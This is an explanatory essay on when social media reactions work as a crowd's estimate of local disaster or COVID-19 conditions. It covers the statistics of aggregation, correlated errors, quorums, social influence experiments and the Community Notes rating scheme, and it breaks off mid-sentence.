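# Wisdom of crowds in social media: when online reactions track local conditions better than official sources

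## What does it mean to read online reactions as a crowd's estimate?

Twitter posts about COVID-19 jumped across Italy between 21 and 24 February 2020, much more in some regions than in others. Italian authorities published their first official regional figures on 24 February, when most regions still reported no cases. Turiel, Fernandez-Reyes and Aste (2021), in *Wisdom of crowds detects COVID-19 severity ahead of officially available data*, found that the regions where the largest share of social media users had posted about COVID-19 generally had the most deaths on 7 April.

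They credit the match to the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the combined judgement of many people can be more accurate than that of most individuals in the crowd, and sometimes more accurate than that of experts. But an online reaction, meaning a post, repost, vote or comment that someone makes without being asked, is an unusual kind of judgement. Hardly anyone tweeting in Lombardy that February was trying to estimate deaths in April, so this case is messier than the standard example of a wise crowd.

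### Galton's ox

At a livestock show in Plymouth, England, visitors could buy a numbered card for sixpence and write down what a live ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards and discarded 13 as defective or illegible, leaving 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) took the median, or middle guess, as the crowd's answer. It was 1,207 pounds, 0.8 percent above the actual dressed weight of 1,198 pounds. Most competitors were further off, with half of them guessing below 1,162 or above 1,236 pounds.

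Galton made some errors in copying his numbers. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to the worksheets and found that the median guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean guess was also 1,197. James Surowiecki, whose 2004 book *The Wisdom of Crowds* brought the contest to a wide audience, compared the mean with the misprinted weight, so he called the crowd's guess "essentially perfect" without knowing it was exact.

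Galton preferred the median for a democratic reason: a majority of the competitors would reject any other value as too high or too low. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, add the practical reason that a few wild guesses have little effect on it. A single guess of a million pounds would have more than doubled the mean of Galton's 787 guesses but barely changed the median.

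Galton's ox contest at Plymouth proves less than its fame suggests. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) shows that a median beats at least about half the crowd, whatever the crowd knows. If the true weight lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every guess below the median, and the same holds the other way round. The Plymouth median did much better than that. On the corrected figures it missed by 11 pounds, and Galton's table of the guesses implies that fewer than 15 percent of competitors came closer. But this was a single contest, picked out afterwards because it came out well.

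The other complaint, made the same year, was about Galton's comparison of his competitors to average voters. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that the great majority were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and judged an animal's meat weight for a living. If so, Galton had averaged the estimates of specialists. The objection weakens the contest as an argument for democracy, but it somewhat strengthens the analogy with social media in a disaster, where the people posting from a flooded town also know something that outsiders do not.

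### From guesses to posts

Dietrich and List define a judgement as a value that a person assigns to a variable, and an aggregation rule as a way of turning many people's values into one collective value. At Plymouth the values were weights in pounds. The rule need not involve an explicit vote, and Dietrich and List include animals that settle on a direction of travel by "voting with one's feet." A post can pass as an implicit vote of this kind, but it lacks a number. Someone who writes that the sirens have not stopped all night, for example, has not assigned a value to the death toll.

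The researcher has to supply the number, usually by the crude method of counting each person who posts about the event as one and each person who does not as zero. The average is the share of people who posted. If 300 of 10,000 residents post, the crowd's figure is 0.03.

That figure measures how many people post. Reading it as an estimate of deaths, damage or water depth requires assuming that worse conditions lead a larger share of people to post, and that this relationship is roughly the same from place to place. Galton didn't need such an assumption because his competitors directly estimated the weight he wanted to know. Whether a count of posts can be trusted depends mostly on this assumption, and the statistical reasons why averaging cancels individual error matter only if it holds.

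The conditions of entry differ too. Galton thought that the sixpenny fee kept jokers out, that the prizes made people try, and that the guesses were "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory and the like." Posting is free and carries no prize for accuracy, and people often post because of passion or because of what they have just read. In *Social Media in Public Opinion Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Murphy, Link and colleagues (2014) note that survey respondents typically give information when prompted, while social media users post what they want, when they want, and can edit or delete it later.

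The hardest difference to handle is that a survey researcher knows who received the questions and did not answer, while a researcher counting posts has no such record. A resident who posts nothing about a storm may be safe, have no account, or have no electricity, and the count is zero in each case. According to *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey*, only a small fraction of a percent of people online discuss any given topic on a given day, whereas election surveys have response rates of just under 10 percent, which pollsters already regard as poor. A researcher using posts also doesn't choose the question, and the same article concludes that a traditional survey probably has the smaller error on anything it asks about directly.

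However, people who post without being asked a question cannot be steered by its wording, an advantage that *Measuring relative opinion from location-based social media* notes in connection with election polling. *Social Media Analyses for Social Measurement* also raises the possibility that posts need not come from a representative set of people, so long as they distil a wider conversation. This seems more plausible for hazards than for opinions, because one resident's photograph of a flooded street shows how deep the water is for all the neighbours, while one resident's opinion doesn't tell a pollster what the others think.

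### Volume, intensity, sentiment and content

Researchers take several different quantities from the same stream of posts, and a result for one does not carry over to another.

Post volume is the number of posts, or of people posting, about a subject in a given place and time. Counting posts gives more weight to accounts that post more often. Turiel and colleagues instead count the distinct users who post in a region each day, which keeps Galton's rule of one vote per person, since an account that tweets about the virus fifty times in a day counts once.

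Post intensity is post volume divided by the number of residents or active users, and studies of Twitter often call it tweet intensity. Suppose 200 people post about a flood in a city of 10,000 users and 50 post in a town of 1,000. By volume the city looks worse off, 200 to 50. By intensity the town does, at 5 per hundred users against 2. For Hurricane Matthew, *Leveraging Twitter to gauge evacuation compliance* defines the measure for each county as

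storm-related tweets ÷ active Twitter users.

The denominator in that study is an estimate, because the researchers assumed each user lived where that user tweeted most. They excluded counties with 50 or fewer active users, where a few people could change the ratio substantially.

Sentiment is the emotional tone of the posts, positive or negative. It can track the effects of a disaster. *Quantifying societal emotional resilience to natural disasters from geo-located social media content* reports that community sentiment fell during four hurricanes and returned to its usual level within one to two weeks of landfall. Tone is a less reliable measure of other things, such as support for a policy. Li (2026), in *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens*, gives the example of a post that is full of fear about COVID-19 but supports the lockdown. A program that scores only tone would group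 this post with complaints.

Content is what the posts report, such as a collapsed bridge, a water shortage or a missing relative. Extracting it used to require narrow keyword rules or large hand-labelled samples, but language models have made it much easier. *DisImpact* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort Reddit, TikTok and YouTube posts about the 2024 Atlantic hurricanes and the 2025 California wildfires into ten kinds of impact, from casualties to political blame. It then combined each kind's weekly share of the posts with the level of public engagement. The shares varied widely by platform. Damage to infrastructure and utilities made up 18 percent of the relevant hurricane posts on Reddit, 25 percent on TikTok and 40 percent on YouTube.

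### Better than which official source, and in what way?

An official source, in this literature, can be a public body's measurement, its model or its announcement. Measurements, such as river gauge readings and counts of certified deaths, are usually the most reliable of the three, but gauges cover only certain places and death certificates take time. A model calculates what probably happened from other information, such as the damage a storm of a given strength should do to the buildings in its path. It can cover every street within hours but may be wrong about any of them. Smithsonian Magazine's *Twitter May Be Faster Than FEMA Models for Tracking Disaster Damage* describes a comparison between tweets about Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the damage models of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). An announcement is what an authority tells the public, which may lag behind or differ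 from what officials know.

A crowd can do "better" than an official source by giving an earlier signal, showing finer local detail, or coming closer to the truth. Only the last implies that the official source was wrong. Nowcasting, the practice of estimating present conditions before the official measurement is available, aims for an earlier signal, and a crowd can provide one even if the official figure turns out to be entirely correct. Residents can also fill in detail about the streets between two accurate gauges. The Italian tweets gave an early signal, but they cannot have been more truthful than the official death counts, because Turiel and colleagues used those counts to score them.

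Every such claim needs a ground truth, a later or better measurement to check the estimate against, and it often comes from the same authorities. Yao and colleagues, who call official assessments "systematic but slow," validate their index against FEMA's records of public assistance and NASA's satellite detections of fires. Both are sensible choices, but aid records show damage only where someone applied for aid, so if the crowd correctly noticed damage elsewhere, the comparison would count that as an error.

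Official counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths both had gaps. Early case counts were too low because few people could get a test, so *Evaluation of Twitter data for an emerging crisis*, on the first wave in the United Kingdom, compares tweets with deaths instead, as the Italian study does. Death counts are more reliable, but *Conventional and frugal methods of estimating COVID-19-related excess deaths and undercount factors* lists reasons to doubt them: too little testing, deaths without a medical certificate, and deaths outside any hospital or clinic. Many researchers therefore prefer excess mortality, the number of deaths above the number expected from earlier trends.

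When an online signal and an official figure disagree, the disagreement alone cannot show which is wrong. Finding out requires a third measurement that is as independent of both as possible. In the Hurricane Sandy comparison, the researchers used insurance claims as well as FEMA's data.

### Rank correlation and R-squared

Studies that compare posts with a ground truth mostly report one of two kinds of score. Take five invented towns after a storm.

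| Town | Posts per 1,000 residents | Rank by posts | Damage per resident | Rank by damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 10 | 1 | $200 | 1 |
| Dale | 8 | 2 | $40 | 2 |
| Cedar | 6 | 3 | $20 | 4 |
| Birch | 4 | 4 | $30 | 3 |
| Ash | 2 | 5 | $10 | 5 |

A rank correlation measures how well the two columns put the towns in the same order. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version starts from the differences between the two ranks. With no ties, it is

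1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of places. Here Cedar and Birch are each out by one, the squared differences sum to 2, and the score is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's version looks at pairs of towns. Of the ten possible pairs, posts and damage agree on nine about which town was worse and disagree on one, which gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The two scores describe the same data, so a Kendall figure in one study and a Spearman figure in another are not directly comparable.

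R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a statistical model accounts for. Without any posts, the natural guess for every town would be the average damage, $60, and the squared errors of that guess sum to 25,000. The straight line that best predicts damage from posts reduces the sum by 61 percent, to 9,790, so R-squared is 0.61. That is much less impressive than 0.9 because the line predicts $138 of damage in Elm, where the actual damage was $200. The posts put Elm in the right place in the order, but the estimate of its loss was far too low. That error matters to an agency setting a budget, but not to one deciding where to send the first crew, which needs only the order.

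R-squared also changes with the scale. Fitting the line to the logarithm of damage, as Turiel and colleagues do with deaths, raises it to 0.79 for the same five towns but leaves both rank correlations unchanged. Similarly, Dietrich and List point out that the mean of several experts' estimates of an earthquake's severity depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic, whereas a median requires only that the estimates can be ranked.

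With few places, either score can be high by chance. There are 120 ways to rank five towns, and five of them would score 0.9 or higher on Spearman's measure, so posts unrelated to damage would score as well as these about one time in 24. Turiel and colleagues check for this by randomly shuffling their data and scoring the shuffled versions.

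## Why can many noisy reactions add up to an accurate estimate?

Suppose the water in a street is 60 centimetres deep and each resident guesses its depth from a window. People may tend to guess a little high, perhaps because the water hides the kerb. The average error over the whole population is the crowd's bias, b. Each resident's guess also differs from the crowd's average for personal reasons, such as looking from too far away or misremembering the height of a gate. These personal errors average zero over the population, and the average of their squares is the variance, s².

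Now take the average of n residents' guesses. The bias passes into it unchanged, because the average of n copies of b is still b. The personal errors partly cancel. The expected squared error of the average is

bias² + variance of the average,

and the two terms simply add because the personal errors average zero whatever the bias is. If the personal errors are also independent, so that one resident's error gives no clue to another's, their sum has variance n × s². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

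expected squared error = b² + s²/n.

If residents share a bias of 5 centimetres and have personal errors of about 20 centimetres, one resident's estimate typically misses by 20.6 centimetres and the average of 100 residents by 5.4. The average of 10,000 still misses by 5.0 because averaging doesn't remove the shared bias. The first 100 people therefore remove nearly all the error that averaging can remove.

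The same arithmetic applies to the guesses about Galton's ox. If the guesses followed a bell-shaped spread, the competitors' individual errors were about 55 pounds, and averaging 787 independent guesses would cut that to about 2 pounds. The formula doesn't explain why the competitors had so little bias, but Perry-Coste's point about their trades might.

Crowds with less practice make worse estimates. In *Human biases in body measurement estimation*, Martynov et al. (2020) collected 45 guesses of height and weight for each image of a person. Averaging about 30 guesses was enough to make the random error very small, but the averages were still too inaccurate for any practical use. More guessers would not have helped, and using the median instead of the mean did not help either.

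Crowds of experts can be biased too. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined 8,650 sets of economic forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters. The mean forecast beat most of the economists in 66.8 percent of the sets and all of them in 1.7 percent. When they replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who disagreed just as much but had no bias, the figures rose to 99.8 and 16.3 percent. In 85 percent of the real sets, the mean forecast's error was larger than chance would readily explain in an unbiased crowd.

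The comparison is slightly unfair to crowds. In one case, 85 percent of the 39 economists beat the mean because four others had submitted extreme numbers. The median could not have been beaten by so many of them. The test for bias also assumes that economists' errors are independent, so if a surprise recession caught them all out, the test would count their shared error as bias.

In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) put 1,000 questions on 50 subjects to nearly 2,000 people online and took the median or most popular answer as the crowd's. On a single question, the crowd's answer ranked at about the 65th percentile of individual answers. Over all 20 questions on a subject, the crowd ranked at about the 85th percentile, because it rarely did poorly, while even the best individuals sometimes did. That consistency matters when judging dozens of towns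 at once.

*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) defines the amount of a crowd's wisdom as the expected difference between individual error and crowd error. By that definition, a crowd can be wise but badly biased, because it only has to be more accurate than its individual members are on average. Someone choosing between posts and a river gauge needs to know how large the crowd's own error is.

### Diversity helps only if accuracy holds up

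The social scientist Scott Page popularised another way of dividing up a crowd's error, the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity.

Here crowd error is the squared error of the average guess, and average individual error is the mean of the members' squared errors. Diversity is the mean squared distance between the members' guesses and the average guess. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits the same identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994. For example, three neighbours might look at the 60 centimetres of water.

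| Neighbour | Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 225 | 400 |
| Ben | 60 | 0 | 25 |
| Carla | 90 | 900 | 625 |
| Average | 65 | 375 | 350 |

The average guess is 5 centimetres too high, so the crowd error is 25, which is 375 − 350.

This follows from algebra, so it holds for any set of guesses, even if they aren't independent, as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out. The crowd's squared error never exceeds the average of its members' squared errors, but an individual member can still be more accurate than the crowd, as Ben is here.

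More diversity doesn't necessarily make a crowd more accurate, though people often take the theorem to mean that it does. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) attributes this mistake to Page himself. If Carla guesses 150 instead of 90, diversity rises from 350 to 2,150, but average individual error rises more, from 375 to 2,775, so the crowd's error rises from 25 to 625. In forecasts of US output, Reia and Fontanari found that the crowd's error tended to be larger when economists disagreed more, with a Spearman correlation of 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 for a year ahead.

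Averaging helps when guesses fall on both sides of the truth, which psychologists call bracketing. According to *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, bracketing is common in a large crowd whose members judge independently. If their judgements are heavily correlated, most fall on the same side and averaging improves the estimate very little.

### Correlated errors

Residents of one town hear the same sirens, the same broadcasts and the same rumours, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The variance of the sum now has n terms of s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of r × s², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives

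variance of the average = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n = r × s² + (1 − r) × s²/n.

The last term shrinks as the crowd grows, but r × s² stays the same. With personal errors (s) of 20 centimetres and a correlation (r) of 0.05, the average of the residents' estimates will typically be off by at least 4.5 centimetres, however many residents there are and even with no bias.

The effective sample size is the number of independent people who would give the same variance. Setting s² divided by that number equal to the formula above gives

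n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

| People | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 20 | 5.0 |

If the correlation r between any two people's errors is 0.05, which most people would struggle to notice, the average of 10,000 people's estimates is only about as accurate as the average of 20 independent ones. Adding more people can't raise that equivalent number above 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low." *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) notes that any number of perfectly correlated experts are no more accurate than one. Using the same r for every pair is a simplification, which *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) also makes. That paper attributes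 the correlation to common sources of information or similar methods.

People can agree without their errors being correlated. Two neighbours who both post because there is water in their kitchens agree because both are right, and r concerns only their mistakes. People can also share mistakes without communicating. *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of voters who cast secret ballots after hearing the same witness. If the witness misled one voter, the witness probably misled the others too. Copying adds to the correlation, and people on social media usually see other people's posts before writing their own.

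During a single flood, nobody can tell whether an error shared by residents is a one-off or a consistent bias. If a broadcaster exaggerates the depth and every resident guesses 10 centimetres too high, the average is 10 centimetres too high whether or not the error recurs in later floods. Researchers can tell the two apart only by comparing several floods. They can then measure a consistent bias and subtract it, but they can't do this for an error that is too high in some floods and too low in others.

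*Majority rules*, a review of experiments on how people combine opinions, reports that participants consistently fail to take correlation between sources into account. In one of the experiments, the researchers told participants that the forecasters' errors had a correlation of about 0.8. At that level, even an unlimited number of forecasters provides only as much information as 1.25 independent ones. Someone scrolling through a thousand alarmed posts, who isn't told how correlated they are, is likely to make the same mistake.

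### Majorities, silence and thresholds

Averages suit quantities such as depth. For yes-or-no questions, the classic result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each member of a group votes for one of two answers and is right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each member is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time.

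The theorem reverses if members do worse than chance. When each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 2 percent. This mainly harms people who do not know it is happening. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that learns from past outcomes how to use each adviser. It can make use of advisers who are worse than random, since consistently bad advice also carries information. However, it needs a record of outcomes, which a town that has not flooded in decades does not have.

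Shared evidence also weakens the theorem. Under the more realistic assumptions in *Jury Theorems*, a very large majority is only as reliable as the evidence its members share. If that evidence points the wrong way in one case out of five, a million voters will be wrong about as often. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, a study of animal groups, describes accuracy rising with group size and then falling, because the cue that every animal perceives comes to dominate the decision. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* reports that even modestly correlated information can make a majority of the earliest deciders less accurate than one individual picked at random. That result comes from a model of decisions, not from posts, but it is a reason for caution about the first hour of posts after an event.

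Majority rule can't detect danger if each post counts as a vote for "danger" and each silent user as a vote for "no danger." The great majority of users post nothing about even a serious flood, so "no danger" would win every time.

Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show that the problem is the majority rule. Each member has one probability of raising the alarm when there is danger and another when there is none. A group does best to act when the share of members raising the alarm passes a threshold, or quorum, set between those two probabilities. If members judge independently, a large enough group will then almost always be right, even if both probabilities are far below one half. In one simulation, a large group was less accurate than a single member under majority voting, but almost perfectly accurate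 with a quorum of 3.5 percent.

A count of posts can work in the same way. Suppose 0.5 percent of a town's 100,000 users post about flooding on a night when there is none nearby, and 0.95 percent post on a night when there is. If users decide independently, the count will typically be within about 30 of 500 on the first night and of 950 on the second. A threshold of 700 posts would almost never give the wrong answer, even though more than 99 percent of users post nothing on both nights.

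### Two towns

A fixed threshold depends on knowing how much people post when nothing is wrong locally, and national news can change that overnight. Comparing towns on the same night seems to avoid the problem, since the news reaches all of them.

Two hypothetical towns, A and B, each have 100,000 users. Something alarming is witnessed by 10 percent of users in A and 2 percent in B. Each witness has a 5 percent chance of posting about it, and everyone else has a 0.5 percent chance because the event is on the national news. In A, the 10,000 witnesses are expected to write 500 posts and the other 90,000 users 450, for a total of 950. In B, the 2,000 witnesses are expected to write 100 and the other 98,000 users 490, for a total of 590.

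The post counts rank the two towns correctly, even though nobody in either town estimated anything. But they badly understate the difference. Witnesses were five times as common in A, yet A has only 1.6 times as many posts. As news coverage increases, the gap in posts narrows further and can then reverse.

| Posting rate among non-witnesses | Posts in A | Posts in B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% in both towns | 950 | 590 | 1.61 |
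| 2% in both towns | 2,300 | 2,060 | 1.12 |
| 2% in A, 2.3% in B | 2,300 | 2,354 | 0.98 |

In the last row, B overtakes A although conditions in both towns are unchanged. This takes only three more posts per thousand non-witnesses in B, which might happen because a well-known local journalist covers the story or because B has a younger population.

In general, if a share w of users are witnesses, and witnesses post at rate p and others at rate q, then

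share of users who post = q + w × (p − q).

The count therefore rises in a straight line with the share of witnesses, starting from q rather than from zero. A researcher who knew that q was 0.5 percent could subtract 500 posts from each town's total, leaving 450 and 90, which restores the fivefold gap. Finding q is difficult because it can't be measured on an ordinary day, when the event is not on the news. A researcher might be able to estimate it from a town that saw the same news but had no witnesses.

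Sampling noise is small compared with the effects in the table. If users post independently, chance typically shifts the gap between the two counts by about 39 posts in the first row, where the gap is 360, and by about 65 in the second, where it is 240. The extra news-driven posting in the last row adds 294 posts to B, more than four times the typical shift from chance.

In the last row, more data would make the wrong order more likely. With 100,000 users in each town, luck would still put A ahead, which is the correct order, about one time in five. With a million in each, it would do so less than one time in a hundred. Similarly, in Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict when each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

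Correlation between users can make the ranking unreliable even in the first row. Causes specific to each town, such as a local radio presenter asking listeners for photographs, might give any two of its users a correlation of just 0.001 in whether they post. By the formula for effective sample size, 100,000 users would then be equivalent to about 1,000 independent users, and chance would move each count about ten times as far as before. B would have the higher count nearly one time in five. A cause that affects both towns equally matters much less, because it raises both counts without changing their order.

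### What an informative count requires

The formula for the two towns also shows that a count is reliable only if people have local information, so that the share of witnesses is larger where conditions are worse. If everybody learns of a danger from the same national broadcast, the count measures the reach of the broadcast, and collecting more posts won't help identify which town is in trouble.

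Posting must also rise with danger. If witnesses post at the same rate as everyone else, p − q is zero and the count stays the same however great the danger is. If they post less, because they are busy escaping or have lost their electricity, the count falls as danger rises and the worst-hit town looks the calmest.

Finally, the other causes of posting must be similar from place to place, both for witnesses and for people reacting to the news. If witnesses in A posted at a rate of 1 percent instead of 5, perhaps because they were older, A would produce 550 posts and B would produce 590, even when news coverage was lightest. Dividing by the number of users doesn't correct this, because both towns have the same number of users.

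These conditions don't have to hold perfectly, especially when the places being compared are very different. If 40 percent of users in A had witnessed something alarming instead of 10 percent, A would have 3,200 posts in the last row of the table to B's 2,354, and the louder news in B would not have mattered. Uneven posting is most likely to mislead when the places are in similar trouble.

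## How well do online communities judge when members see one another's views?

When people read one another's posts, their errors become more correlated, so a very large crowd can be no more accurate than a small one. But people can also learn from what they read, and in some experiments the crowd became more accurate as a result.

### Guessing in company

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers within 40 percent of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between rounds, students saw none of the others' answers on two questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's estimates on the remaining two.

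Students who saw others' answers moved their own estimates towards them. The spread of estimates shrank sharply, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. The students still became more confident.

The word "undermine" in the title is a little strong for this result. By the diversity prediction theorem, if diversity falls and crowd error stays the same, average individual error must fall too. So the typical student's answer improved even though the group's did not.

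Outsiders who look at the spread of a group's answers are the most at risk of being misled. Lorenz and colleagues scored each group by how close the truth lay to the middle of its 12 estimates. The score ran from 6, if half the estimates fell on each side of the truth, down to 0, if all were too high or all were too low. Seeing other members' answers lowered the score by about one point. An official who received 12 similar estimates might mistake the agreement for certainty, even if all 12 were too low.

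*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a larger experiment with a more encouraging result. Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar. Most worked in networks of 40. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in centralised ones one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest. Participants first guessed alone, then twice saw the average of their contacts' guesses and revised their own. Another 320 people revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

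| Condition | Change in error of the mean | Change in error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with others | Not significant | Not significant |
| Decentralised network | −10% | −12% |
| Centralised, central person's guess pulled towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| Centralised, central person's guess pulled away from the truth | +19% | +32% |

Overall, the centralised trials did not reliably improve accuracy, because the central person was about as likely to reduce it as to increase it. Becker could tell these two cases apart only by knowing the right answers, which the participants did not know. The spread of guesses fell by about the same amount in both kinds of network (43 and 42 percent), so the loss of diversity can't explain why only the decentralised networks reliably improved.

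Becker's explanation is that people with better first guesses revised them less. They therefore influenced others more than others influenced them, which moved the group's average towards their guesses. The correlation between a person's initial error and the size of their revision was 0.41. This was partly because accurate people's guesses already tended to be close to their contacts' average, but a correlation of 0.25 remained after Becker adjusted for that.

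Every student in the Zurich groups saw the same information about everyone, so these groups were decentralised too and, on this account, should also have improved. They improved slightly, especially when students saw the average. Becker's simulations suggest that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a gain of this size reliably. Lorenz and colleagues explain the gain differently. Most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses made the displayed average too high, so it happened to pull the low guesses up towards the truth.

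Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that unequal influence tended to make the mean more accurate when first guesses included a few very large ones, and less accurate when the guesses were more evenly spread. The Zurich students' first guesses for Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre, had a mean of 2,644 and a median of 130. If one student who guessed 130 had held a third of the influence, and the mean of all the guesses the other two thirds, the group's answer would have been 1,806. That is closer than 2,644 but still far less accurate than the median. A researcher who collects the guesses can therefore limit the effect of the very large ones by taking the median, without giving anyone extra influence.

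The effect of seeing other people's answers depends partly on how accurate those answers are. In experiments in France and Japan, Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, showed participants either one earlier answer or the average of three. Unknown to the participants, some of those answers came from artificial participants that always gave the correct figure. The median response was to move about a third of the way towards the displayed figure, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the group's accuracy improved. People moved further when the displayed figure was further from their own guess. This helps when the figure is good, but it could also make a startling false rumour more influential than a slightly wrong one.

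### When one person keeps too much influence

Becker's networks had 40 members, while a social media platform may have hundreds of millions. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2007) modeled what happens as a network grows. Each person starts with an independent estimate that is right on average, then repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, possibly including themselves. If views can travel from anyone to anyone else, people normally end up agreeing on one figure. That figure is a weighted average of all the first estimates, and each person's weight in it is called their influence.

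Golub and Jackson proved that the agreed figure approaches the truth in ever larger networks if, and only if, the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. If the first estimates have variance s² and the influences are w₁, w₂ and so on, adding up to 1, then

variance of the agreed figure = s² × (w₁² + w₂² + …).

With n equally influential people, each w is 1/n and the variance is s²/n, as it is for any average of independent guesses. But if one person keeps an influence of w, the variance can't fall below w² × s², no matter how many others join.

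Suppose everybody listens equally to themselves and to one celebrity, who listens equally to everyone. The celebrity's influence on the final view settles at about one third, whether there are a thousand followers or ten million. The sum of everyone's squared influences is then about one ninth, so the network's final view is only as accurate as the average of nine independent people.

Having many followers is not enough to cause this. In the simplest case, where attention is mutual and people listen equally to all their contacts, the group's collective judgment goes wrong only if one person keeps a fixed share of all connections as the network grows. A small group that gets some attention, even indirectly, from everyone can have the same effect.

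The assumption that everyone starts with an independent estimate fits disasters poorly, because most people online have seen nothing themselves. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops this assumption and finds that some networks that would otherwise have combined everyone's information may reflect only a fraction of it. The group's conclusion then depends much more on which informed people the others happen to hear from.

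### One early vote

Unlike people voting on a website, participants in most of these experiments knew that there was a correct answer, and many earned money for getting close to it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured how much website votes depend on earlier votes, using a news site where readers rate one another's comments. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the site resembled Reddit and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly gave each comment an artificial positive vote, an artificial negative vote or neither, so comment quality could not explain later differences between the groups.

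A positive vote made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25 percent on average. A negative vote had no matching effect, because other users tended to correct it. The tendency to follow earlier votes also varied by topic.

Since a comment has no correct score, the experiment measured herding, not a loss of accuracy. An equal boost to every comment would not have changed their order. But the first vote depends partly on who happens to be online, so two equally good comments can end up with very different scores. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence. More voters do not necessarily fix it, because later voters see the score that earlier ones produced.

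It is encouraging that users corrected unfair negative votes, but they needed a way to vote in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks a much-shared flood rumour is false cannot subtract a repost, and a reply disputing the rumour adds another post about the flood.

### Judging the news

The question of whether a news story is true comes closer to having a right answer, and researchers can compare a crowd's judgments with those of professional fact-checkers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) review several such tests in *Birdwatch*. Pennycook and Rand found in 2019 that people on both sides of US politics largely agreed about the quality of news sources. Allen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the ratings of small, politically balanced groups predicted whether most fact-checkers would judge a headline true or false.

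Claims that need outside evidence are harder to judge. Wojcik and colleagues cite one study in which well-informed lay raters, even with help from algorithms, did worse than professionals, and another in which a large enough panel of informed lay people did better than three expert journalists. Professionals may have an advantage because they readily leave a page to check its claims elsewhere. In another study, this habit seemed to explain why fact-checkers evaluated online information better than students and even historians with doctorates.

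In tests like that of Allen and colleagues, the researchers chose the headlines and balanced the raters' politics, so the results show how well an organised crowd can judge, which is not quite the same as how well a community judges when left to itself. Volunteers choose what to rate, and Wojcik and colleagues report that contributors to Twitter's fact-checking scheme tended to rate material from political opponents. A simple vote in such a scheme might reflect how many raters each side had rather than whether the material was accurate.

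### How Community Notes chooses a note

That scheme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch on Twitter (now X) and has since been renamed Community Notes. Volunteers write notes adding context to posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note to everyone only if it passes a series of tests.

Under the original rule, a note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be "helpful." Any group that supplied that share of the ratings could get a note published, even if everyone else disagreed. Twitter replaced the rule with a program designed to separate a note's helpfulness from its appeal to one side.

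The program converts ratings to 1, 0.5 or 0 and looks for numbers that best predict all of them using

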